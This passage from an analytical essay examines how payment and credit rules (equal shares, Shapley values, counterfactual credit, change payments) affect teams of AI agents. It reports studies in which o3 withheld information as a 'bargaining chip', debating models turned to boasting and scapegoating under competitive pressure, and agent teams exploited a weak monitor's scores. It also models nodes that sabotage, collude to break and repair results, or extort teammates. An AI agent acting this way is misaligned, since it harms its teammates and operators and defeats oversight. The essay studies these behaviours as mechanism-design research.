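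*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the agents' side. In its model, agents know the average output their efforts will produce but not how it will vary, and they judge each contract by its worst case. Unless every agent's contract is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of output, the only equilibrium that holds under every possible pattern of variation is one where nobody makes any effort.

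These results support equal division less than they first appear to. They support paying each agent a share of the joint result, but the shares need not be equal. The zero-effort theorem also assumes that the team produces nothing if any one agent makes no effort, which is untrue of B and C in the running example. And the theorem compares only contracts based on the team's total output, so it doesn't rule out using evidence about what each node did. The models also often exclude fines. For example, the team model of Dai and Toikka, which *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends to randomised contracts, requires every payment to be at least zero.

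The strongest practical argument for the simple rules may be that they never lead an operator to blame the wrong node. Suppose an operator fines whichever node its judge blames for a failure. If the fine is 90 and the judge wrongly blames A one time in ten, A pays an average of 9 for every result that C destroys, on top of losing its own payment. Under equal division, A loses only the 30 it would have earned.

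## What do unpunished nodes have reason to do?

A node that loses nothing by spoiling a correct result has no financial reason to check its own edits. Some payment rules even make destruction profitable. A node's owner can break a result and get paid to repair it, spoil a rival's work to win a prize, or demand payment for leaving good work alone. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains why sharing out the value of the final result does not generally solve the problem.

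### Skipping the check

Suppose A, B and C can each check their own step at a cost of 4, and each unchecked step spoils the result one time in ten. If the others check, C's check saves 9 on average (a tenth of 90), which is more than it costs. But C doesn't receive that 9. With a fixed fee of 5, C keeps 1 if it checks and 5 if it doesn't. Under improvement pay with a zero floor, C earns nothing in either case, so it loses 4 by checking. Equal division gives C a third of the benefit, or 3, which is less than the check costs.

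Under equal division, A and B face the same choice. If all three nodes check, each keeps 26 after costs. If none of them checks, the result is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and each node's expected payoff falls to about 21.9. But a node that starts checking alone lowers its own expected payoff further, to 20.3.

In general, a node that receives a share s of the value V will check only if the check costs less than s × p × V, where p is the chance that an unchecked edit does harm. In a team of 100 that splits 90 equally, with the same one-in-ten risk, a check isn't worth making if it costs more than 0.09.

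A node on a fixed fee has no reason to prefer preserving the result or destroying it if both take equally little effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* shows how language models behave when their choices don't affect their own payoff. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, and the agents started with different pieces. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. False values halved the revenue from the task, and only the recipient bore that loss.

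A simple program that requested and sent everything completed 204 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that total, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. When the researchers automated the sending, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work. The paper does not report how often the models falsified values, so it is evidence about withholding rather than corrupting a result.

The payoffs in the basic experiment did not reward withholding, so the agents' withholding shows poor cooperation. A second experiment paid senders 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared truthfully. With this bonus, the number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100, and GPT-5-mini's output rose by 75%. When the researchers explained the best strategy and paid no bonus, output rose by 99% for GPT-5-mini and 83% for o3, so the instructions helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did but helped o3 less.

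The paper separates unwillingness from inability less clearly than it appears to. When the researchers automated the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, and they attributed the low score to withholding. But o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information to complete, down from 95%. The number of requests may have distracted it.

### Breaking a result in order to repair it

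Under improvement pay with a zero floor, an owner who controls both C and D can profit from destruction. In the repaired case, C loses nothing for destroying the result and D earns 90 for restoring it, so the owner collects 90 and the buyer pays 180 in total.

The owner only has to make two trivial edits. Separate owners could agree to do the same. C loses nothing by destroying the result, so any split of D's 90 leaves both better off. The computer scientist Eric Baum found a related problem in artificial economies of learning programs, where an agent could make money while harming the system.

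D profits because its pay falls as the quality of the work it receives rises. Other rules besides improvement pay have this flaw. If a maintenance contract pays 40 for rescuing a broken program and 5 for looking after a working one, the maintainer gains 35 by breaking a working program and then rescuing it.

Contract theorists often rule out such payments by requiring *monotone pay*, meaning nobody's payment may fall when output rises. Robert Innes used a condition of this kind in a 1990 paper on contracts between an investor and an entrepreneur. If the investor's return fell as profits rose over some range, the investor could gain by damaging the business. With this condition and limited liability for the entrepreneur, the best contract in Innes's model is ordinary debt. The investor takes all the profit up to a fixed sum and nothing above it, so higher profits never reduce the investor's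 return.

The condition has to cover the state of the work when D receives it, as well as the final result. A condition on the final result alone would not stop the scheme with C and D, since D earns more when the final result is better. One way to cover both is to pay only for value above the highest level the result has already reached, which is how some investment funds charge performance fees. D would then earn nothing for restoring A's result. But an independent D that repaired an honest mistake would also earn nothing, so if repairs cost anything, D would have no reason to make them and the buyer would be left with the broken result. Charging C 90 would remove the joint profit and keep D's reward, if C can pay.

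### Spoiling a rival's work

When pay depends on rank, a node can gain as much from damaging a rival's work as from improving its own. Suppose two nodes write competing versions, and the node with the better version earns 60 while the other earns 30. If an extra point of lead raises a node's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, it raises the node's expected pay by 0.60. The node can gain that point by making its own version one point better or the rival's one point worse. A self-interested node will do some of each until the next point takes the same effort either way.

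A larger gap between the prizes increases both productive work and sabotage. The economist Edward Lazear concluded in 1989 that this gives firms a reason to keep pay differences small. That reason is stronger for shared code, because one wrong character can break a program that might take hours to improve by one point.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested competitive pressure on four leading models of the time: Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers described the debate in the prompt as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that losers would be removed from the platform. They compared this with an ordinary debate between the same models.

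| Task | Score in ordinary debate | Score under pressure | Competitive language in ordinary debate | Competitive language under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Research proposals (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The competitive-language score is the average of an AI judge's ratings, from 0 to 4, for boasting, aggression, inflammatory tone and flattery. It rose much more on the open-ended tasks, which had no correct answer to settle the contest. Adding a neutral judge who commented on each round lowered the score to 0.71 for the essays and raised their factuality to 0.36, but the same kind of judge reduced accuracy on the search questions from 0.20 to 0.10.

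The models did respond to a stated incentive, since the experiment varied the competitive instructions. But nobody trained or paid them according to whether they won, and the dramatic wording may have encouraged them to act out a role. The agents also could not edit one another's proposals, so the experiment could not show the kind of sabotage Lazear analysed. A variant in which agents voted to eliminate the worst proposal comes closer. On the essays, the average rating for scapegoating, meaning a vote against a rival to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

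Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* concludes that competition is useful only as a way of extracting information. For example, if every node does badly on the same task, the task was probably hard, and comparing the nodes avoids punishing them for that. Such comparisons are safest when the nodes cannot interfere with each other's work. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux's *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (2024) surveys the literature on when to use relative or joint pay.

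### Why sharing the result is not enough

Joint pay removes the prize for beating a teammate, but it cannot in general make every node work as hard as the team needs. In Holmström's model, the operator sees only the total output, which rises smoothly with each node's effort, and each node cares about its pay minus its costs. Holmström showed that if the budget must balance at every level of output, no payment rule makes the efficient level of effort every node's best choice.

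Suppose three nodes are working at the efficient level and producing a value of 90. At that level, the last bit of effort costs each node about as much as it adds to the output, so any one of them can save about 1 by letting the value fall to 89. The operator sees 89 and can't tell which node slacked. To deter all three, it has to cut each node's pay by about 1, or 3 in total. But budget balance allows total pay to fall only as much as the output did, which is 1, so at least one node gains by slacking.

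*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof, which also covers payment rules with sudden jumps. The rules may include fines, but fines don't help if the money goes back to the other nodes, because the group as a whole still loses only 1.

A rule can avoid this problem by cutting the group's total pay by more than the fall in output. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each sum must exceed that member's cost of effort, and the sums must add up to less than the output. With three nodes, the rule could pay each node 25 if the output is worth 90 and nothing if it is worth 89, so a node that slacks to save 1 in effort would lose its payment of 25.

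When damage happens by chance, the group may need fines as well. Suppose again that a check costs 4 and removes a one-in-ten risk. If each node earns 25 for a correct result and pays 16 for a wrong one, the difference is 41, so a check is worth 4.10 to the node, just more than it costs. Without fines, each node would have to earn more than 40 for a correct result. The three nodes together would have to earn more than 120, but the result is worth only 90.

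Somebody has to keep the money that the nodes forfeit. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that once output falls short, all the members would like to abandon the agreement and share what they have produced. An outsider who is entitled to that output will hold them to the agreement, but will also profit from failure. In the example with a fixed sum of 25, the outsider keeps 15 if the value is 90, but all of it if the value falls to 89. The outsider could pay C 30 to let the value fall and still keep 59. A buyer who both collects the fines and judges the work can more simply use a correct result and declare it wrong.

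Monotone pay is meant to prevent this problem, but here the problem affects the person enforcing the rule. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) uses this problem to explain why such schemes are less common than direct supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising.

Rasmusen also considers punishments that keep the money inside the team. After a failure, a "scapegoat" contract fines one member at random and divides the money among the others. A "massacre" contract fines everyone except one random member, who takes everything. These lotteries can induce efficient effort if the members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. They seem poorly suited to AI nodes whose owners spread their risk over thousands of jobs. After a complete failure, three equally treated nodes would each receive 0 on average under either lottery. Equal division gives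 the same average, so the lotteries add no deterrence for an owner who cares only about the average.

Holmström's result also depends on the operator seeing only one total. *Joint Production in Teams* proves that budget balance, limited liability and efficient effort can coexist, except in unusual cases, if the output has enough separate dimensions. With three or more nodes that each make one choice about effort, two dimensions are enough. Software often provides more, such as separate test results for each feature.

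An operator that cannot impose fines can still choose how to distribute bonuses. *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, by Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, uses a model where payments cannot be negative. It finds that an agent's incentives should be stronger the more its own effort adds to output and the more it prompts useful effort from others. For agents who value money in the same way, this generally means unequal bonuses.

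### A group penalty for language models

A recent training method uses the same idea of punishing everybody for failure. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, present MAC-SPGG, short for Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game. Language models work in sequence, each seeing either the previous model's output or all the earlier outputs. The last model's score counts as the team's score. Node i receives the reward

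R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n)F − P·1[F < B] + γ(c_i/B)F,

where ℓ_i is the node's cost, n is the number of nodes, F is the final score, B is the score needed for success and c_i is the score of the node's own output. The term 1[F < B] equals 1 if the team fails and 0 otherwise, so P is a penalty that every node pays for failure. The numbers ρ and γ set the size of the shared reward and of a bonus for good individual work. Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough compared with the costs, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every node contributes and the team succeeds.

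In an example with nodes A, B and C under this rule, a correct output scores 1 and a wrong one scores practically 0. The success threshold is 1, ρ = 3, γ = 2 and P = 5, with costs left out. Each node receives 1 + 2 = 3 if C passes A's result on, and −5 if C destroys it. C therefore has a strong reason to preserve the result, but if C destroys it, A gets the same punishment as C even though A's work was correct.

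An earlier version of the paper, by Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), would have given A a higher reward. The bonus in that version depended only on the node's own score, so A and B would each have received 2 − 5 = −3, and C would have received −5. The published formula multiplies the bonus by the final score, so A loses it whenever C ruins the result.

The researchers tested the method on SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, all small models. They compared teams with and without the mechanism, including teams of three copies of Qwen. The mechanism raised accuracy from 68–72% to 72–80% on MMLU and from 74–79% to 93–96% on GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K gain only brought teams back to the level of a single Qwen model, which scored 89% without any examples to follow. Because the comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off, it can't show how much the failure penalty contributed.

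The order of the models mattered even with the mechanism in place. Teams that ended with Qwen scored 69% to 78% on MMLU. Teams that ended with SmolLM2, the weakest model, scored 44% to 56%, although Qwen alone scored 66%. The paper does not count how many correct answers the last model spoiled, but a score so far below Qwen's suggests it spoiled many. A penalty can give a weak model a reason to preserve a correct answer without giving it the ability to recognise one. The training also left each model unchanged, adjusting only a small controller that guides how the model writes.

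### What accurate nodes lose

When nodes go unpunished for destroying correct results, accurate nodes find it hard to compete. In the example with checks, a careful node has to charge at least 4 to cover its costs, while a careless one can profit by charging 1. A buyer who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper node. The careful node must then stop checking or leave the market.

A group penalty deters carelessness but also charges accurate nodes for mistakes they can't prevent. Under the rule that pays 25 for a correct result and charges 16 for a wrong one, a careful node keeps 21 after paying for its check if everyone else is careful too. If C spoils one result in ten regardless of the penalty, A's average profit falls to 16.9. A's owner would earn more in a team without C, so accurate nodes have a reason to choose their teammates carefully. They may not be able to do so in an open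 market, where strangers can join a job.

A node that loses little by destroying a result can use the threat to extort money. Suppose A will earn 90 if the customer accepts its result, and C earns a fixed fee regardless. C can threaten to overwrite the result unless A pays. C loses nothing by carrying out the threat, and A is better off paying any amount below 90 than losing the result. A backup weakens C's position, because if A can restore its work for 1, it has no reason to pay C more than 1 each time.

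Under the group penalty, C would also lose 41 if it carried out its threat to ruin the result. But A and B would lose 82 between them, and in a team of 100 under the same rule, the other members would together lose 99 times as much as C. Whether they give in to the threat depends on whether they believe C would accept its own loss. They have more reason to believe it if C has little reward left to lose.

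The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* showed a milder form of this behaviour. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. No such phrases appeared in the notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the instructions never mentioned bargaining and o3 could have given it away for free.

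## Can credit for marginal contribution charge the destroying node?

Credit for marginal contribution can charge a destroying node, but the size of the charge depends on what the other nodes did. In the running example, leave-one-out credit charges C the full 90 if nobody repairs the damage and nothing if D does. The Shapley value charges C 45 in the first case and 15 in the second. Neither rule requires knowing what C intended, but both require an estimate of what the other nodes would have produced without C, which causes most of the practical difficulties.

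### The two formulas

A node's *leave-one-out credit* is the value with all nodes present minus the value with that node removed. If N is the set of all nodes, node i receives

v(N) − v(N without i).

The *Shapley value* averages a node's marginal contribution over every order in which the n nodes could join:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of other nodes, and |S| is the number of nodes in S. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the nodes in S come before i.

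In the unrepaired case, leave-one-out credit gives C a credit of 0 − 90 = −90, because A and B would have delivered a correct result without C. A gets nothing, because the result is worthless with or without A. The Shapley value averages each node's contribution over all joining orders. In half of the orders, A joins before C, so A adds 90 and C removes it. In the other half, C joins first and has nothing to destroy, and A then adds nothing because C ruins its work. A therefore averages 45 and C averages −45.

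B never changes any value, so for the repaired case we only need the orders of A, C and D:

| Joining order | A adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 90 | −90 | 90 |
| A, D, C | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, D | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C, D, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| D, A, C | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| D, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 75 | −15 | 30 |

The two rules compare as follows:

| Rule and case | A | B | C | D | Total |
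|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, unrepaired | 0 | 0 | −90 | – | −90 |
| Shapley, unrepaired | 45 | 0 | −45 | – | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, repaired | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| Shapley, repaired | 75 | 0 | −15 | 30 | 90 |

Leave-one-out credit breaks budget balance in both directions. In the unrepaired case, it collects 90 from C and pays A nothing. In the repaired case, it pays out 180 for a result worth 90. Shapley payments always balance, so A's 45 in the unrepaired case comes entirely from C's fine.

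C would have received 0 under either rule for passing the result on, so both give it a reason to leave A's work alone. Suppose again that a check costs 4 and removes a one-in-ten risk of spoiling the result. If nobody repairs mistakes, both rules also give C a reason to check, because the check saves it an average of 9 under leave-one-out credit and 4.50 under the Shapley value. If D repairs every mistake, the check saves C nothing under leave-one-out and an average of 1.50 under Shapley, so C stops checking. Skipping the check does no harm if D's repairs are free, but it is wasteful if each repair costs more than 40.

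Neither rule stops an owner from breaking a result with C and repairing it with D. The owner earns 90 under leave-one-out credit and 30 − 15 = 15 under the Shapley value, where the 15 comes out of A's share. Yang and colleagues argue that sabotage can't raise a node's share because it shrinks the total to be divided. That is true when C acts alone, but D's repair restores the total to 90. A single node that made both edits would gain nothing, since A alone already produces 90. The scheme therefore needs two registered nodes, which may be easy to arrange in an open market.

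### When two nodes each ruin the result

Suppose a second destroying node, E, joins the unrepaired case and also replaces whatever it receives with a wrong result. If either C or E is removed, the other still ruins A's work, so leave-one-out credit gives every node 0. The Shapley value gives A 30 and charges C and E 15 each, because A joins before both of them in a third of the orders, and whichever destroying node joins next is charged the full 90.

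Philosophers call such harm *overdetermined*, because more than one act was enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully say that its node made no difference, so leave-one-out credit charges neither. The Shapley value charges both, but the total fine shrinks as the number of destroying nodes grows. With k destroying nodes, A joins before all of them in 1/(k + 1) of the possible orders, so the fines add up to 90/(k + 1). An owner who runs nine copies of C instead of one pays 9 in total instead of 45, and A's reward also falls to 9.

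The same problem arises with good work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which three agents submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3, while leave-one-out credit gives each agent zero.

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer another way to handle overdetermined outcomes. They define an agent's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's own act decisive. C becomes decisive if E changes its behaviour, so C and E each have responsibility ½. Fines in that proportion would be 45 each and cover the whole loss. But degrees of responsibility don't generally add up to 1, so a payment rule would have to rescale them. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*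 (2014), each voter in a 1001–0 election has responsibility 1/501, for a total of about 2, while the six winning voters in a 6–5 election have responsibility 1 each.

It also helps to compare what agents did with the best they could have done, instead of with their absence, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) do in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. If C's best action is to pass the result on, the Shapley value on this baseline charges C the full 90 in the unrepaired case. If C and E both destroy the result, and each could only have passed its input on or replaced it, they pay 45 each, so copying C no longer reduces the total fine. But the method only distributes blame, so A needs a separate payment for its work. It also charges nobody in the repaired case unless D's repair costs something, because the team has achieved the best possible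 result.

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the Shapley value has a flaw on this baseline too, because it can blame an agent more after the agent changes its behaviour in a way that improves the team's result. The leave-one-out counterpart, which charges each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, avoids that flaw but can charge far more in total than was lost. Suppose C destroys the result and D could have restored it but did nothing. Either could have prevented the loss of 90 alone, so the rule charges each of them 90, or 180 in total. In the case of C and E, the same rule charges nobody.

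### From difference rewards to COMA

In reinforcement learning, leave-one-out credit is known as the *difference reward*. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces it to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 1999. The difference reward is appealing for training because the subtracted term, the team's reward without the agent, does not depend on what the agent does. Any action that raises the agent's credit therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount.

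*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds on a variant that Wolpert and Tumer called *aristocrat utility*. It subtracts the team's expected reward if the agent chose again in its usual way while the other agents' actions stayed fixed. Suppose C passes on 90% of correct results and destroys the rest. The expected team reward is then 81, so C gets 9 for passing a result on and −81 for destroying it.

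These credits average zero however C behaves. If C destroyed every result, the expected value would be 0, and C would receive zero credit each time. Aristocrat utility is therefore useless as a payment rule on its own. It can still work in training, which only requires a comparison of an agent's actions with one another.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which applied this idea to deep learning. COMA trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. *CASI* (2026) explains that COMA averages over one agent's possible actions, while a standard difference reward removes or replaces the agent. The critic must cover every combination of the agents' actions. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with team size.

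### Estimating credit in teams of language models

A language model's action can be an entire message, so nobody can list all the alternatives. Recent methods instead change part of a recorded run, sample a few new messages, or analyse the text the agents have written.

The proposal by Yang and colleagues stays closest to the Shapley formula. Their replays keep the recorded messages up to the absent agent's first turn, and the remaining agents write new messages from there.

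Yang and colleagues also divide each agent's Shapley value among its messages. A judge labels a message +1 if it contributed to the agent's overall effect, −1 if it worked against that effect, and 0 if it did neither. Message t receives

φ_i × [1/k + λ(s_t − s̄)],

where k is the number of messages the agent sent, s_t is the label, s̄ is the agent's average label and λ is a setting of at most ½. Suppose C sent two messages in the repaired case, a warning that its figures were uncertain (−1) and the wrong replacement (+1). If λ is ¼, the replacement accounts for 11.25 of C's fine of 15 and the warning for 3.75.

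Yang and colleagues ran no experiments, so they have no results to compare with a shared reward. Their objection to credits that sum to zero looks weak in the unrepaired case, where credits of 45 and −45 identify C quite clearly. The objection is more convincing when a repair fails. E might have been trying to correct C's error, but if its faulty patch would also have overwritten A's correct version, E loses 15, the same as C.

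SHARP, a tested method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that hands out subtasks and workers that carry them out. After a run, SHARP masks one worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is correct without it. The worker's credit is 1 if the answer is correct only with the contribution, −1 if it is correct only without it, and 0 if masking makes no difference. The paper calls this an approximation to the Shapley value, but the formula is leave-one-out credit.

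SHARP then adds together 0.9 times this credit, 0.9 times the team's score, and a small reward for valid tool use. Without the tool reward, C would get −0.9 in the unrepaired case. In the repaired case, C would get 0.9, all from the team's score, while A and D would get 1.8 each. The planner's credit is an average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so harm done by workers it should not have called does not lower this part of its reward.

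SHARP raised the average score on four benchmarks to 32.56, from 30.81 for MATPO, a similar method that uses only a shared reward. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, where the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent baselines comes from averaging MATPO with three weaker systems, one of them untrained. The gain over MATPO alone is 5.7%. Training with negative credit reduced the share of worker calls that harmed the answer from 5.48% to 4.40%, so most of the harm remained.

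COSAC, the method Deshmukh and colleagues propose, keeps every agent. It fits a simple model that predicts the team's reward from the agents' actions. It then holds one agent's actual message fixed, resamples the later agents' responses several times, and averages the predicted rewards. Next it resamples that agent's message as well and subtracts the new average. The fitted model, rather than the real grader, scores all these continuations.

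The basic model predicts the reward as a sum with one term per agent, so its charge for replacing a result can't depend on whether that result was right. Suppose A is right half the time, and C independently replaces A's result half the time. The best model of this kind charges C 45 for every replacement, although the true loss is 90 if A was right and 0 if A was wrong. Adding terms for pairs of agents fixes this example, and Deshmukh and colleagues used such terms in their coding experiment.

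That experiment trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer on ten programming tasks, with three runs per task. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared reward. But one task accounted for 81% of the gain, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the final reward was the same in 22 of the 30 pairs of runs. COSAC also did better on ten science questions when the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the right answer, averaging 0.721 against 0.663. When the reward counted each agent's own correctness instead, the shared reward ended slightly ahead, at 0.922 against 0.903. These results suggest that COSAC can speed up learning in small teams, but there is little sign that it improves the final result on the coding tasks.

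Jiang and colleagues assign credit without reruns. In their *semantic cooperative games*, a language model reads one recorded run and traces each valuable part of the final answer back to the messages that support it. If an answer needed both A and B, they share the credit. They compared the method with exact Shapley values in 50 medical cases, each with three agents working independently. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact ones, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out credit, and it used 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation. They did not train any agents on these credits, so the study does not compare them with a shared reward.

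The method's guarantee also doesn't apply here, because Jiang and colleagues prove that their credits equal Shapley values only if no agent's output masks another's, and C's output masks A's. In their model, if the grading scheme only awards points, adding an agent can never lower a team's value, so C can't receive negative credit. In the repaired case, A and D would get 45 each and C would get 0.

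The method can charge C if the grading scheme deducts points for specific errors, but it made mistakes in assigning such deductions. In one medical case, all three agents failed to oppose an unproven treatment. Splitting the blame equally would have deducted 3 points from each agent, but the method deducted all 9 from one.

A low credit can also hide how much damage a node could do. Jiang and colleagues tested a workflow in which the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work. That agent earned very little credit in normal runs, but corrupting its output greatly lowered the team's score. A deposit based on past credit would therefore be far too small for that node.

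### The cost and reliability of reruns

Exact Shapley values require the value of every coalition. Four nodes form 16 coalitions and 20 nodes form more than a million. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling joining orders instead, which takes about 200 reruns for ten orders of 20 nodes. But C's fine in the repaired case comes from only one of the six possible orders of A, C and D, so ten random orders would miss it entirely about 16% of the time, however many nodes like B were also in the team. Leave-one-out credit needs just one rerun per node, but in SHARP's experiments even that roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

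Reruns can also give a different answer each time. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a method called C3, which goes back to a saved point, replaces one message and lets the later agents finish the job again. If the log contains everything that affects what happens next, the estimate of the message's effect is right on average. This is not guaranteed if a later agent relies on something outside the log, such as a web page that has since changed.

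With n alternative messages and c reruns of each, the random error in a message's credit has variance σ²n/(c(n − 1)), where σ² is the variance of the final reward once the message is fixed. If the later nodes deliver a result worth 90 half the time and 0 otherwise, four alternatives with four reruns each give a typical error of 26. This error is too large to fine a node after a single job, although the errors would average out over many jobs.

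Even so, reruns can be much better than a critic's predictions. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four reruns each and compared the rankings with those from 16 reruns. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, than one trained with a shared-reward method.

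Deshmukh and colleagues found the opposite when they gave each method the same number of reward evaluations in a simulated game with ten agents. C3's average shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.273, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward and 0.102 for COSAC. C3 did worse because it used many of its evaluations on reruns. Better credit for each run may not help if it leaves too few runs to learn from.

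### Values for teams that never ran

C's leave-one-out fine of 90 in the unrepaired case depends on the do-nothing baseline. If the operator instead assumes a typical replacement would have spoiled one result in ten, the fine falls to 81. Under the same assumption, an honest node in C's position earns 9 for passing on a correct result.

Deleting a node can also put the others in a situation they would never normally face. Chen and colleagues prove that when later agents read the deleted message, removing it changes the mix of inputs they receive, and that more reruns do not remove the resulting bias. They instead replace the message with others that the same agent might have written. This solves the problem for training, but it has the same drawback as aristocrat utility in a market: it compares each node with its own usual behavior.

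Owners can also exploit credit rules that depend on hypothetical teams. Suppose B and C have the same owner, who programs C to destroy the result only when B is absent. The customer receives A's correct result from the actual run, but a rerun without B fails, so leave-one-out credit pays B 90 for doing nothing. The Shapley value pays B 30 and charges C 15, leaving the owner with a profit of 15. An operator who controls every node can rule this out, but one who has to call outside services again for each rerun can't.

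### Weak graders

Every version of marginal credit depends on scoring the final result correctly. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the example of a harmful worker involves a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal political parties did not yet exist. When that report was masked, the system answered "Democratic-Republican" and the grader accepted this wrong answer, so the accurate worker received negative credit.

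A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade the same answers three times, with its randomness setting at zero. For 22% of the grading criteria, the three verdicts differed for at least one combination of agents. They left these criteria out of their main comparison, so the accuracy they report applies to the criteria that were graded consistently.

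*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, tested whether the credit rule affects how much a team exploits a weak grader. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to write code. The reward came from a smaller monitor model, Llama-3.2-3B, which read the agents' conversation and code but not the tests. Park compared a shared reward, separate grades for each agent, and a counterfactual credit, which was the monitor's original score minus its score after one agent's contribution was resampled. Park calls this last rule COMA, although it uses extra calls to the monitor instead of a trained critic.

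| Credit rule | Code that passed the tests | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The narrower gap is encouraging, but counterfactual credit doesn't correct the monitor's mistakes. Across all the tests, the monitor's scores averaged 0.73 for code that worked and 0.61 for code that failed. If those averages applied to the running example, replacing a correct result with a wrong one would lower its measured value by only 0.12 × 90 = 10.8, so C's fine in the unrepaired case would be about 11 instead of 90. If the monitor scored C's wrong version higher than A's, C would earn a reward.

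The improvement in training also did not generalise. With counterfactual credit, the pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13 over 240 steps, but on 50 new problems it stayed at 0.60 during the second half of training. The shared reward reached 0.50 on those new problems, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. Park tested one pair of models on one kind of task and did not include a deliberately harmful agent, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactual credit would have restrained one.

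## Can each node be paid for the change it makes?

An operator can pay each node for the change it makes if someone can later measure the quality of the shared result before and after the node acted. A *change payment* equals the quality after the action minus the quality before it, so a node that makes the result worse owes money. A change payment compares two versions that existed, whereas marginal credit depends on estimates of what other teams would have produced.

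If quality means value to the customer, the change payments in the running example are:

| Case | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 90 | 0 | −90 | – | 0 |
| Repaired | 90 | 0 | −90 | 90 | 90 |

The payments add up to the value of the final result in both cases, so the budget balances. A keeps its 90 even if C ruins the result, because C's fine covers it. C can't shrink the fine by running copies of itself, as it could under the Shapley value. The first copy pays 90, and the others pay nothing because they only replace one wrong result with another.

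C also owes 90 whether or not D repairs the damage, so a check that costs 4 and removes a one-in-ten risk always saves C 9 on average. Under marginal credit, D's repairs took away C's reason to check. Charging C the full 90 can make the incentive too strong, however. If D can repair the result for 2, C still has reason to spend 4 on a check that saves only 0.20 in repairs on average.

C earns nothing for preserving good work, so a careful C would lose the 4 it spends on the check and might refuse the job. A fee of 5 per call would leave a careful C with 1 and a careless C with an average loss of 4. The customer would have to pay that fee on top of the change payments.

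### Scoring rules

Often nobody can tell yet whether a claim in the shared result is true, so nodes have to state probabilities. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the stated probabilities and what later happens. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can't raise their expected score by stating anything other than their true belief. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper, such as one that pays 100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the true outcome. Under that rule, a node that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true expects a payment of 58 if it states 70%, but 70 if it states 100%.

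The logarithmic rule is proper. It gives a score of b ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to the true outcome and b scales the score.

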